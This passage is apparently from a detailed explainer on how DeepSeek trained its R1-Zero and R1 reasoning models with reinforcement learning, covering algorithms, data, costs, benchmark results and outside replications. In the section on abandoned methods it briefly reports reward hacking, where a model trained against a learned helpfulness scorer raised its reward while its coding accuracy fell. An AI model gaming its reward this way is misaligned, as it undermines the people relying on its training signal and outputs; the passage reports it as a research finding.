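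DeepSeek tested both algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion were active. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its λ setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly matched GRPO when λ was 1.0.

The setting controls how much PPO relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. At 0.95, the influence of later events shrinks by 5% per token, so a prediction error 100 tokens later gets about 0.6% of its full weight (0.95¹⁰⁰). In a long response, the final reward then has almost no effect on the early tokens except through the value model. At 1.0, it affects them at full weight. DeepSeek's result is about what one would expect if the value model's predictions were poor. The test covers one small model on one task, and it is stronger evidence that GRPO needs less compute and tuning than that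 it learns better.

PPO usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at every token, so the penalty builds up over a long response and may discourage the model from writing at length. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the quantity it maximises. DeepSeek thought this difference mattered for a model that needed to think for longer.

### Questions and settings

DeepSeek lists four sets of reasoning questions, all in Chinese or English:

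| Subject | Questions | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation |
| Programming | 17,000 | Code, run against tests |
| Science | 22,000 | A multiple-choice option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number |

The mathematics problems range from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek excluded proofs because programs can't easily check them. The programming set consists of contest problems with hidden tests and, according to the text of the supplement, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In each bug-fixing task, the model gets a description of the bug and must fix the program so that it passes its tests. The logic set mixes brain-teasers from the web with generated puzzles, such as ciphers and the "24 game", in which the player combines given numbers to make 24.

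The science questions, nearly half of them chemistry, have four to eight options each. Guessing is a bigger problem here than in mathematics. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random 16 times has a 99% chance of being right at least once, and the algorithm will then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the correct guess.

At each training step, DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses. It ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. It sampled responses for 16 steps at a time, so it generated a new batch about 650 times. It used a temperature of 1, which means it drew tokens according to the model's own probabilities. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 3 × 10⁻⁶.

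DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit to 65,536. R1-Zero's training was therefore not completely hands-off, and its learning curve is harder to interpret because the model could produce longer responses in the last fifth of the run.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps would use 332,800 questions, counting repeats. Guo and colleagues say the run lasted 1.6 epochs, or passes through the question set, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. But the four sets contain only about 80,000, or 88,000 if the first figure excludes the bug-fixing tasks. Adding the general questions about helpfulness and harmlessness that DeepSeek used for R1 would not bring the total to 208,000 either.

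R1-Zero may have used a larger collection, which would explain the discrepancy. Guo and colleagues refer readers to the list of question sets when they describe R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, not when they describe R1-Zero. But this is a guess, and neither version of the paper gives an explanation. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, because with 80,000 questions the model would have gone through each one about four times.

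### The cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours. That is roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The better-known figure of $294,000 also includes training R1 and creating its fine-tuning data.

Pretraining is by far the largest cost left out of R1-Zero's price. Wang and Kantarcioglu put it at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at the same price per GPU-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 was in addition to about $6 million for the base model. R1-Zero's price is best read as the cost of adding reasoning to a strong model that has already been pretrained.

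The figure also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. DeepSeek does not report the cost of those experiments, its unsuccessful trials or its researchers' salaries.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 3.6% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, a ratio that is more informative about scaling than the price. A run ten times as long would have taken about a third as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and a run a hundred times as long would have taken more than three times as many. GPU-hours only roughly measure computation, since chips often do less arithmetic per hour when sampling text than when pretraining. Still, DeepSeek could perhaps have increased reinforcement learning tenfold at a modest cost compared with pretraining, but after that it would have become a major expense.

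### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

DeepSeek first tried smaller base models, one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, DeepSeek's main validation set. As their responses got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves instead of using the extra reasoning. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

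DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, whether they scored final answers or individual steps, mainly because the model being trained might learn to exploit them, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have taken more computation and complicated training.

DeepSeek's published evidence for this comes from a different setting, in which it trained a model against a learned scorer for helpfulness. The reward rose over several hundred steps while accuracy on Codeforces programming problems fell. A helpfulness scorer is not designed to recognise correct code, so the result shows that reward hacking happens, but not that a learned scorer for mathematics would have failed as badly. DeepSeek also found that a language model could check answers reliably if it had the reference answer to compare them with, at least when the answers were short, so giving the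 scorer the correct answer seems to matter most.

Process rewards raised further problems. DeepSeek found it hard to define a "step" in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. Labels from models were not good enough, and labels from people were too expensive to collect at scale. DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are good at choosing among finished responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. But it concluded that in large-scale training the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

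In its trial of Monte Carlo tree search, DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its solutions into tagged steps. It then searched for answers to the training questions, using a pretrained value model to decide which partial solutions to extend. It trained both the main model and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. This is close to how AlphaZero learned to play Go and chess.

But a chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every point. DeepSeek therefore capped how far the search could extend each partial solution, which sometimes left the model stuck on a mediocre approach. DeepSeek also could not train the value model, which guided every step of the search, well enough for each round to improve on the last. Search did help at answer time with a value model that was already trained.

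Process rewards, tree search and PPO all need a network that can judge unfinished reasoning. DeepSeek had trouble with this in all three cases, and GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't require it. That is probably the best technical explanation for why such a simple recipe succeeded, but it is a weak reason to think the alternatives can't work. DeepSeek gave no scores for its failed trials of process rewards and tree search, and it explicitly declined to conclude that these methods can't work.

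### Peer review and what is still missing

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to be peer reviewed. According to Scientific American, the referees' comments led DeepSeek to tone down its humanlike descriptions of the model and to clarify technical details, including the kinds of training data. The Nature version also added the settings, question counts, costs and comparison with PPO.

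The referees also asked where R1's abilities came from. In January 2025, media outlets had reported that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by those models, but acknowledged that V3-Base's training data included some AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but he thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek's training method probably worked well enough without such examples.

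DeepSeek also applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Because of the release date, text from o1 cannot explain the gain, although text from earlier models could have helped. The experiment also suggests that size alone does not explain why DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model failed.

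Anyone can download the weights of R1-Zero and R1, along with code for running them and samples of the data. DeepSeek has not released the full question sets, the pretraining data or the training code. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a published commentary that criticizes the Nature paper for unclear disclosure of its training data and for being difficult to reproduce. The criticism is fair with regard to exact reproduction, but other groups could still test the method by assembling their own questions and writing their own training code.

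## What the R1-Zero training run showed

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME throughout training. Its single-answer accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, and a majority vote over 64 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. Guo and colleagues report that human competitors averaged 37.8%. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported a single-answer score of 71.0% and the same 86.7% for voting, so older accounts may use the lower figure.

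These scores are close to o1's, which were 74.4% for a single answer and 83.3% with voting. The 2024 AIME had two papers of 15 questions each, so R1-Zero's lead with voting was one problem (26 correct against 25).

The AIME score may be slightly inflated, for two reasons. DeepSeek used the AIME as its main validation set, so it chose models and methods partly by their scores on it. The questions were also public before July 2024, when V3-Base's training data ends. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics, but acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases.

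The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad (CNMO) is a better check, because V3-Base's training data predates it. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model built on the same base, scored 43.2%. Memorised answers can't explain much of that gap.

### Accuracy and length rose together

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Later versions of the model therefore used more compute on each question, which makes it hard to tell from the accuracy curve how much of the improvement came from training compute alone. Separating the two would require testing the same version of the model with different amounts of thinking time. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), a study of R1's chains of thought, points out that DeepSeek had not done this for either R1-Zero or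 R1.

Accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. Part of this jump may have occurred without the model learning anything. A response that hits the limit stops before it gives an answer, so it counts as wrong even if the reasoning was going well. A higher limit lets some of those responses finish and count as right. The model can also learn from the longer solutions, which could not earn a reward before. Testing the step-8,200 checkpoint under both limits would show how much each effect contributed.

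Either way, part of the late rise followed a decision by DeepSeek, not just more of the same training. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the curve to estimate what another 10,000 steps would have achieved, though it is no objection to the final model. The curve is also plotted against steps rather than computation, and because responses kept getting longer, the later gains took more computation per step.

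Guo and colleagues also tracked accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, which people have rated from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest). Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

On the two hardest levels, the error rate fell by a factor of roughly four and a half, from 22% to 5% on level 4 and from 45% to 10% on level 5. DeepSeek emphasises the large gain on level 5, but those problems also had the most room for improvement. The early plateau on easy problems is what one would expect from GRPO, since the model learns nothing from a training question that it always gets right.

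### Counting reflective words

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero began to check its work and try alternative approaches as training went on. To measure this, three people at DeepSeek chose ten words that suggest reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start.

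This count is decent evidence that the model did more checking per problem, but it doesn't show that the model's writing became more reflective. R1-Zero's responses had become much longer, and words like "but" and "however" turn up in almost any long piece of writing. If a response grows tenfold and contains seven times as many of these words, they have become rarer per token.

The word "wait" is more informative, because longer responses alone can't turn a nearly absent word into a common one. R1-Zero hardly used it early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. That may be right, but the evidence is weak, because there was only one run and the sharp increase came at around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

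A model can also recheck its work more often without doing it well. Marjanović and colleagues describe R1's attempt to count the ways of seating eight people at a round table when three of them want to sit together. R1 found the correct answer, 720, in its first pass. It then went back over the problem about twenty times, got 240 by one method and 480 by another, and kept returning to ideas it had already examined. They call this habit "rumination". DeepSeek trained R1 differently from R1-Zero, so the example doesn't show how often R1-Zero did the same, but it does show why how often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of its reasoning ability.

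### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence from the run is one response by a partly trained R1-Zero. The task was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. In January 2025, DeepSeek wrote that this was also an aha moment for its researchers and that it demonstrated the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.

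DeepSeek printed only part of the response, which breaks off before any answer. The model had made no mistake in that part. The equation it set aside is correct and factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, from which the answer, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, follows fairly easily. After the interruption, the model starts over with the same method, squaring both sides and considering squaring them again. The transcript therefore shows the model stopping to recheck its work, but not catching an error or finding a better method.

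One transcript shows that the model could recheck its work, although DeepSeek had not asked it to and had given it no examples of rechecking to imitate during reinforcement learning. Finding out whether this was typical, or whether it helped, would require many responses and their scores. Finding out whether reinforcement learning caused it would also require responses from the base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that V3-Base already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any such training.

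The human-sounding phrasing seems to matter least. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication in which a model learned to correct itself without ever using it.

### Where R1-Zero got worse

R1-Zero was a poor product because its chains of thought were hard to read and often mixed languages, and it did badly on tasks that its reward did not cover. The table compares four models that all derive from V3-Base. The AIME score for V3-Base is R1-Zero's accuracy at the start of training.

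| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | – | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | – | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | – | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | – | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 58.6% | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
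| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | – | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model produces output in a requested format. V3-Base scored 12 points higher, so reinforcement learning appears to have damaged an ability the base model already had. The rewards covered only correct answers and one fixed format, and did not penalise the model for ignoring other instructions.

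The damage was not general, since R1-Zero scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 20.1% for V3-Base. DeepSeek's training questions for reasoning were not designed to teach obscure facts, so R1-Zero had presumably become better at using knowledge the base model already had.

V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME, so V3-Base's 15.6% understates how much mathematics one could get out of the base model with more conventional training. R1-Zero's lead over V3 is about 39 points, which is still very large but smaller than its 62-point lead over V3-Base.

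DeepSeek blames the mixing of languages partly on V3-Base's training data, which is mostly Chinese and English. The reward didn't depend on language, so training didn't push the model to stick to one. DeepSeek tested a remedy on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model by adding a reward for the share of words in the target language. The model mixed languages more and more during reinforcement learning without this reward, but stayed consistent with it. Adding the reward didn't lower mathematics scores, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores to make the reasoning readable.

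### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems. It did not simply continue training R1-Zero, but went back to V3-Base and used R1-Zero as a source of examples:

1. *A small supervised start.* R1-Zero answered thousands of questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable responses. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples.
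2. *Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems*, much as for R1-Zero, plus the reward for consistent language.
3. *A large supervised stage.* DeepSeek sampled from the resulting model and kept the correct responses, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, then fine-tuned V3-Base again from scratch.
4. *Reinforcement learning on everything*, with automatic checks for reasoning problems and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

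Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. That was about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, which brought it to 77.9%. The fine-tuned model started from V3-Base rather than R1-Zero, so the 19-point gap between them doesn't show that fine-tuning lowered the score. The examples existed only because R1-Zero had already been trained.

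The supervised start also did better than R1-Zero at programming. Here are the scores on the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| V3-Base after stage 1 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| After stage 2 | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| After stage 3 | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 83.5% | 34.4% |

On programming, a model given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning clearly beat one trained with reinforcement learning alone. This is evidence against the view that any supervised start is harmful. It doesn't really test DeepSeek's narrower argument, which is that supervised fine-tuning can hold a model back because human solutions tend to leave out reflection and checking. The fine-tuning examples here came mostly from R1-Zero, not from people.

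The whole pipeline added very little in mathematics. R1 scored about 2 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and about 9 points lower on the CNMO. Most of R1's gains were in programming, following instructions and being pleasant to use. R1-Zero is therefore the cleaner evidence on whether reinforcement learning can produce strong mathematical reasoning, and R1 adds little to it.

R1's chains of thought are also poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself. R1 often writes "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose the more personal style because users found it engaging, and it warns that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead people to trust the model too much. Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's humanlike habits may come from selected and edited training examples.

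### What "without any supervised data" leaves out

DeepSeek's January paper set out to see whether language models could learn to reason "without any supervised data". This is accurate in one narrow sense: during reinforcement learning, R1-Zero never had a worked solution to imitate. It still depended on a good deal of human work:

- Pretraining text, including a large amount of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out.
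- Questions, many of them from contests whose organisers had designed them to be challenging but solvable.
- Reference answers and software tests, without which DeepSeek could not have computed the reward.
- The prompt, which told the model to reason before answering.

The pretraining text is the most important of these, because without it V3-Base would not have generated any plausible solutions. R1-Zero is best seen as evidence that a model already trained on many worked solutions can improve without more of them, not that a model could learn to reason from rewards alone.

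DeepSeek admits that the pretraining text included "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models. If R1-Zero's ability came from those answers, the result would be much weaker evidence for reinforcement learning.

V3-Base is unlikely to have learned from o1's outputs, because its data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning after that. The model-generated answers in its data must have come from earlier models. GPT-4o scored only 9.3% on the AIME, so R1-Zero could not have reached 77.9% just by copying such answers. They could still have helped by giving V3-Base more examples of tidy, step-by-step solutions.

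DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that predates o1, supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek's trained version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Its lead was about as large on the 2025 AIME, at 18.1% to 4.6%, and neither model could have seen those questions in pretraining. A comparison with the base model DeepSeek started from would be better, because the instruction-tuned version had received different training. The experiment also shows only that the method works without text from o1, not that it would produce gains as large as R1-Zero's.

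### Smaller models

The Qwen2-Math result is somewhat at odds with DeepSeek's failure with its own early models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. That failure led DeepSeek to advise other researchers to use large models.

The most likely explanation is that success depends on how often the base model already solves hard problems, and that increasing the model's size is only one way to raise this rate. Alibaba had trained Qwen2-Math specifically for mathematics, so it probably produced more correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reinforce. This is a guess, because DeepSeek gives no scores for its failed models from before or after training.

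DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It used settings and a number of steps close to R1-Zero's, but the learning rate was somewhat lower and the length limit stayed at 32,768 tokens. The trained model scored 47.0% on the AIME, about 31 points below R1-Zero.

Comparing the V3-Base and Qwen2.5-32B runs is the closest DeepSeek's work comes to testing whether the same reinforcement learning does more for a better base model. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so processing a token took roughly similar amounts of computation in the two runs. The large difference in results is therefore probably due more to the base models than to the compute spent on reinforcement learning. But the models came from different companies and had different pretraining data, and DeepSeek doesn't report what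 Qwen2.5-32B scored before training, so it isn't known how much each model gained.

### Imitating a stronger model

DeepSeek then tried a different way to improve Qwen2.5-32B. It fine-tuned the base model on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and here it worked much better:

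| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitating R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model's 72.6% shows that a network of this size can reason much better than it did after reinforcement learning. The obstacle was apparently finding good solutions. Unlike V3-Base, Qwen2.5-32B mostly did not find them through its own attempts, but it could learn them from examples. More training steps or a different setup might have closed some of the gap.

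Distillation helped even very small models. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, higher than Qwen2-Math-7B scored after reinforcement learning, although the smaller model had the advantage of a newer base model.

For a developer with a small model and access to a strong one, imitation is clearly the better choice. Reinforcement learning is still needed to train the strong model, and DeepSeek thinks that going further will take better base models and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek said in its January paper that applying reinforcement learning to the distilled models brought significant further gains, but it gave no scores and left further work on this to others.

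## Attempts by other groups to reproduce the result

Groups that set out to "reproduce R1" often used different methods. Some used zero RL, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Others started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Still others fine-tuned a model on R1's own outputs. This last method can produce a strong model, but it doesn't test DeepSeek's claim, because the model is trained on solutions that reinforcement learning was supposed to find.

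Hugging Face launched Open R1 in January 2025 as a fully open reproduction, but the project is best known for its work on imitation. It published large sets of problems with R1's solutions. Its main contribution to testing zero RL was indirect, because other groups reused the problems. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew on its mathematics set, and the French company Mistral used its coding prompts for one of the models in *Magistral* (2025).

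### Reinforcement learning after a supervised start

The Chinese company Moonshot AI got a similar result to DeepSeek's. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model that scored 77.5% on the AIME, against 77.9% for R1-Zero. Moonshot submitted the report on 22 January 2025, the same week DeepSeek released R1, so neither company had time to copy the other.

Kimi k1.5 relied on long responses instead of tree search, a value model or a process reward model. Its developers let the model work with up to 128,000 tokens of context and found that performance kept improving as they raised the limit. In their view, a longer chain of thought serves the same purpose as a search, because the model has room to plan, try an approach and correct it. They made such long responses practical with "partial rollouts", in which the model can continue an unfinished response at a later training step without generating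 the beginning again.

Moonshot also used a different algorithm from GRPO, a version of mirror descent, which improves the model in stages and penalises it at each stage for moving far from the previous one. The two companies reached about the same score with different algorithms and a similarly simple overall design, so Kimi k1.5 is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work at scale without search or step-by-step rewards. It is weak evidence about what a base model can learn without examples, because Moonshot had first fine-tuned the model on a small set of long chains of thought, and some of its planning and self-correction may come from imitating them.

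Magistral is closer to R1-Zero. Mistral trained its larger model, Magistral Medium, with a modified form of GRPO and no reasoning examples from other reasoning models. AIME accuracy rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, and LiveCodeBench accuracy from 29.1% to 59.4%. But training started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which Mistral had already tuned to follow instructions, so this was not strictly zero RL.

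Mistral put a lot of work into choosing questions. It started with 699,000 mathematics problems and discarded those that were incomplete or hard to check, which left 501,000. An older model then tried each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped the ones the model never solved or nearly always solved. This first pass would have thrown out many hard but useful problems, so Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems and had this stronger model grade the whole collection again. Only 38,000 problems remained. Mistral also removed problems where most of the model's answers agreed with one another but not with the reference answer, reasoning that the reference was probably wrong.

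Mistral's results with smaller models conflict with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had found that a 32-billion-parameter model did far better by imitating R1 (72.6%) than through its own reinforcement learning (47.0%). Mistral ran a similar comparison with its 24-billion-parameter model:

| Training of the 24B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Magistral Medium | 65.4% | 55.6% | 52.2% |
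| Reinforcement learning only | 65.8% | 51.9% | 46.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 70.7% | 62.8% | 55.8% |

For both companies, imitation left the smaller model 7 or 8 points behind its teacher on the 2024 AIME, but reinforcement learning alone worked much better for Mistral than for DeepSeek. That could be due to Mistral's recipe or to a better starting model, and the experiment can't separate the two. It does show that models of roughly that size can score higher than DeepSeek's 47.0% with reinforcement learning alone.

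In early trials described in *Magistral*, Mistral's models mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, as R1-Zero had, and a small reward for language consistency largely fixed this. R1-Zero did worse than its base model on a test of following format instructions, but Magistral Medium scored slightly higher than its starting model on a version of that test (87.4% against 86.8%). Training on mathematics and code therefore does not always make a model worse at following such instructions.

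### Small base models

The cheapest well-known replication is TinyZero, which Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released in January 2025. They trained small Qwen2.5 base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For under $30 of computing, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to propose combinations, check them and try again. This showed that the basic effect does not need an enormous model, but Countdown is a narrow task that requires learning little beyond how to try combinations and check them.

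Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, ran a much broader test, applying GRPO to ten base models from several developers with the same training settings. Each model trained on only about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used no format reward because they found that strict formatting rules discouraged weaker models from exploring.

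| Base model | Average of six mathematics tests, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% | 0.1% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
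| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 43.2% → 56.8% | 3.4% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

Every model's average rose by 9 to 22 points, but the three small models from outside the Qwen family still solved almost none of the AIME problems. Most of Mistral 7B's improvement came from grade-school problems, where its score rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. Some of that gain may not reflect better reasoning, since base models often fail to stop after answering, and learning to stop is enough to raise a score.

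Zeng and colleagues also found that training fails if the problems are too hard for the base model, as one would expect from the zero-reward problem.

The response-length results are probably more important than the accuracy results. Nine of the ten models wrote longer answers after training, and many people had taken length as a sign that a model was learning to reflect. Zeng and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o label four behaviours in the responses: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working through cases. They thought counting words such as "wait", which is roughly what DeepSeek did, tracks these behaviours only weakly.

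Reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking in Mistral Small 24B from almost none of its responses to about half. Checking and working through cases also became three or four times as common in Llama and DeepSeek-Math. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B already checked their work often before reinforcement learning, and how often they did so hardly changed as their answers grew longer. Mistral 7B's answers grew longer because many had turned into gibberish in several languages that continued until the length limit.

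So answers can get longer because the model checks its work more, because it writes more without changing its habits, or because it is broken, and response length alone doesn't show which. The result for Mistral Small 24B is the best evidence in the study that reinforcement learning can make self-checking common in a model that rarely did it before.

The results for Mistral Small 24B also show how much the starting point matters. The base model's AIME score rose from 0.5% to 13.1% in training. *Magistral* reports a separate experiment in which a 24-billion-parameter checkpoint that already scored 32.2% reached 62.5% after training on mathematics alone. Mistral's recipe was also more elaborate, and its result doesn't show how much a model starting at 0.5% would improve.

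Zeng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models on conventional worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the models then explored less and finished with lower scores than models that skipped this step. This fits DeepSeek's worry about human-style solutions. It doesn't contradict DeepSeek's own success with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because those examples came mostly from R1-Zero.

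### Matching DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run

Two groups set themselves a more exact target: DeepSeek's 47.0% with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that anyone can download.

Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached 48.1%. They used PPO, the older algorithm that DeepSeek had avoided, with λ set to 1.0. They found that 0.95 made training unstable, which agrees with the comparison DeepSeek published some months later. They also dropped both the format reward and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The model trained for 1,100 steps on about 129,000 problems, then for 100 more on 13,000 problems it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 tries.

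Hu and colleagues correctly emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek, but this is a misleading measure of efficiency because they used nearly twice as many responses. Each of their steps used 64 responses to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 in total, so their 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million. R1-Zero used about 5.3 million, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run had similar settings.

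Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, had a harder time. Their group, from ByteDance and several universities, started with plain GRPO and got only 30%, which led them to suspect that DeepSeek had left important details out of its January paper. They then added five fixes, one after another, and eventually reached 50%:

1. *Ignoring cut-off responses (30% to 36%).* Punishing a response for hitting the length limit can steer the model away from sound reasoning, so Yu and colleagues left such responses out of the update.
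2. *Raising the upper clipping limit (to 38%).* With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the algorithm stops pushing it up. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is no limit at all. Common choices therefore become more common while rare ones barely move, and soon all the responses to a question look nearly the same. This is called entropy collapse. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, since loosening that could push rare tokens to zero.
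3. *Penalising length gradually (to 41%).* The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480. A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The model gets some warning before the cut-off.
4. *Giving every token equal weight (to 42%).* GRPO first averages over the tokens in each response, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. The model learns too little from good long solutions and gets too little punishment for long gibberish. This fix added only a point but made training more stable.
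5. *Replacing uninformative questions (to 50%).* As the model improves, it gets more questions right every time. GRPO learns nothing from those, so the useful part of each batch shrinks. Yu and colleagues kept sampling until every question in the batch had a mixture of right and wrong answers.

The gain from each fix depends on the order in which Yu and colleagues added them, so the 8 points from the last one do not show that it matters most. They also rewrote problems to have whole-number answers, which are easier for the verifier to check. For example, a problem whose answer is 11 − 2√6 becomes one that asks for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19.

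Their suspicion about missing details was at least partly right, because the January paper had left out the settings, including the very loose ε of 10 in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage. If DeepSeek used a similar value for its 32-billion-parameter run, that run did not have the problem the second fix addressed.

Hu and colleagues did about as well with an ε of 0.2 and none of the five fixes, which is more puzzling. I expect this is mostly because of how they used their samples. They updated the model only once per batch, so its probabilities had not yet changed from those that generated the responses, and clipping had no effect. Yu and colleagues made 16 updates per batch. Hu and colleagues also sampled 64 responses per question, which makes it less likely that all of them are wrong, and used PPO, which does not depend on comparing responses within a group.

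The differences between 47.0%, 48.1% and 50% mean very little, because three points on the AIME is about one problem and each figure comes from a single run. The two projects show that outsiders could match DeepSeek's result on the same base model, and that a plain version of the published algorithm could fall 17 points short of it.

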